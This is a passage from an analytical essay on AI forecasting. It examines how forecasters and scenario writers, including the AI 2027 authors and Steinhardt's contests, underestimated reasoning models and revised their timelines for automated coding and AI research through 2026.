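Cotra's 2020 framework is closer to a failure of imagination, at least about deployment, because it had no way for a smaller model to compensate by thinking longer. By 2023 the problem was mostly that forecasters gave this possibility too little weight. Davidson's draft model included a setting for the tradeoff between training and thinking, but it was switched off. British officials listed research on planning and reasoning among possible developments but built none of their five scenarios around it. Davidson and colleagues complained that the forecasting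 literature had paid little attention to what happens after the initial training run.

Even Aschenbrenner left longer thinking out of his main calculation. He forecast that effective compute would grow by three to six orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about five, counting only bigger training runs and more efficient algorithms. He treated "unhobbling", his term for fixes that let a model use abilities it already has, as a separate bonus that was hard to quantify. Adding his own figure for longer thinking would have raised his best guess from five orders of magnitude to eight. But his forecast about jobs did depend on longer thinking. He expected AI that could replace a remote worker by the end of 2027, and thought this might not need base models much better than GPT-4.

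None of the four works described the recipe that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and none predicted how quickly companies would expand RL. Aschenbrenner's "small amount of RL" fits R1, but not the much larger amount reported for Grok 4 by mid-2025.

So developers' turn to reasoning was unexpected mainly in the sense that few people had planned for it. Anyone who had followed the research could have listed having models think longer as a possibility in early 2024. But scenario writers can't build a story around every possibility, and these four works are easy to pick out now because the technique succeeded.

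### What forecasters got wrong

Forecasting contests measure surprise better than essays do, because the organisers fix the questions in advance. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest on MATH, the set of competition problems from which Ho and Berg later took the hardest level. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but Google's Minerva scored 50.3%.

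That result was an early case of progress without a larger pretraining run. Google made Minerva by fine-tuning its existing PaLM model on scientific text, with about 10% of the compute used to pretrain PaLM. On MATH, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the original 540-billion-parameter PaLM. About a third of the largest Minerva's score came from majority voting. The forecasters had less excuse for overlooking such methods in 2024 than in 2021, when researchers hadn't yet popularised step-by-step prompting.

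Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were much better. The MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast and slightly below what he considered most likely. The result on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile.

Accounts differ on who did worst. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that professional superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier contests, missed by the widest margin and kept underestimating progress in the second year, while machine-learning researchers improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts missed by more than the forecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a larger tournament, in which 169 people made predictions between June and October 2022. It found that experts and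 superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers. Those questions also covered subjects such as renewable energy and bioweapons, so the result is weak evidence about AI forecasts alone.

The best test of forecasts from around the time of o3 is a survey by the website AI Digest, which asked 421 people for predictions about the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their answers with the results. OpenAI's announcement of o3 changed some of the starting scores, but AI Digest didn't update the survey until several weeks after opening it, so some people saw the old scores when they answered.

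| Question | Starting value | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
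| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | – | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with Cybench the main exception. However, the announcement of o3 made two of the questions easier. The model accounted for 22 of the 38.7 points that the best FrontierMath score gained over the whole period, and for nearly two-thirds of the gain on SWE-bench Verified, so people who answered after the announcement had to predict only the rest. Some forecasters took reasoning models into account, arguing that they were especially well suited to programming tasks, and the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high.

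The forecasters did much worse on revenue. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the result.

Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet the group underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. The best results were also becoming more expensive to produce that year. The forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Knowing how well models would do on tests evidently didn't help them much in predicting how customers and the public would respond.

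### How scenario writers revised their work

Some scenarios kept using the old measure after the technology had changed. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, developed a set of scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025, and o1 and R1 both appeared during that time. It chose nine yes-or-no questions about the future, which give 512 combinations of answers, and narrowed these to about ten types of scenario. The team updated the scenarios to reflect events as it worked.

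One of the nine questions is whether anyone can download a "powerful" model, defined as one trained with more than 10^27 FLOP. R1 was trained with roughly 1/250 of that. A policymaker who followed the definition would have recorded no powerful open-weight model in January 2025, even though R1 had just matched o1. None of the nine questions concerns the cost of running a model. The think tank defines useful agents as those that can carry out ordinary work tasks of more than five steps. Because this definition describes what agents can do, a new training method can't make it out of date.

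*AI 2027*, whose lead author was Kokotajlo, made enough specific predictions for its authors to grade. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised the figure to about 75% in July. At 65%, a year of events in the scenario takes about 18 months. The estimate depends a good deal on how the predictions are averaged. Treating them all equally, without first grouping them by category, gave a median of 84%.

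Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, also builds forecasting models that it revises every few months. The first version of its current model estimated when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute such an AI would require. It therefore kept Davidson's central quantity, effective compute, but based the required amount on what AI systems could do instead of on estimates of the human brain.

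*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. With a 4-month doubling time, AI would reach the lower threshold about six months sooner, so perhaps a third of the revision came from lowering the threshold rather than from expecting faster progress.

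By August the team had doubts about relying on time horizons at all. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, note that nobody knows which horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They added two other ways to set the target, both based on what people get out of a model. One uses companies' revenue, and the other uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They extrapolate the amount of uplift above 1, so if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, one doubling makes them twice as fast and another makes them three times as fast.

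Within three months, the new version's forecast of how much AI would speed up progress looked much too low. In the autumn METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team, the forecast chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. The team looked for the cause but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

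### The swing in timelines

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people moved a long way after o1, both earlier and later. The milestones in the table differ, so only changes in forecasts for the same milestone are directly comparable.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Metaculus | Strong AGI | July 2031 |
| January 2026 | Metaculus | Strong AGI | November 2033 |
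| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the AI Futures authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 |

The AI Futures Project considers an AI researcher superhuman if a company would prefer a research staff made up entirely of such AIs to the world's best human researchers working without AI.

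Optimism in early 2025 came partly from AI companies. 80,000 Hours recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company knew how to build AGI, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it was three to five years away. When training on mathematics and code mostly failed to carry over to other tasks, a senior employee at one AI company concluded that an important route to sudden progress had closed, and lengthened his timelines.

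The measured pace of progress changed much less than opinion did. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose as fast in the months after GPT-5's release as in the year before it. Forecasters who extrapolated from the first few months of reasoning models to an imminent breakthrough overreacted, as did those who decided in late 2025 that the gains were nearly over. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress began to speed up in October 2025, just when opinion was calmest.

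In January 2026 Wiblin said he would be "pretty shocked" if companies fully automated AI research in 2027. The following month, his organisation judged that people had probably been too calm in 2025 and were now probably becoming too urgent. Within the year, the AI Futures authors all came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

A forecaster who has accounted for the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Moving a forecast later and then earlier doesn't prove the forecaster made a mistake, because new evidence can point either way. But the 2025 revisions came partly from treating a single technique as all of AI progress, both when it arrived and when its limits became clear.

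The November forecast may repeat this error, this time about AI-driven research rather than reasoning. The forecasters name METR's report as their largest single source of evidence, and its range for the acceleration is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration on a logarithmic scale, its own contribution was between about 1.2 and 2.4 times. The forecasters' methods also give different dates. Their full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, has a median of February 2027, while extending the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The later date leaves out any further acceleration from automation, but staff may also overstate how much AI helps them.
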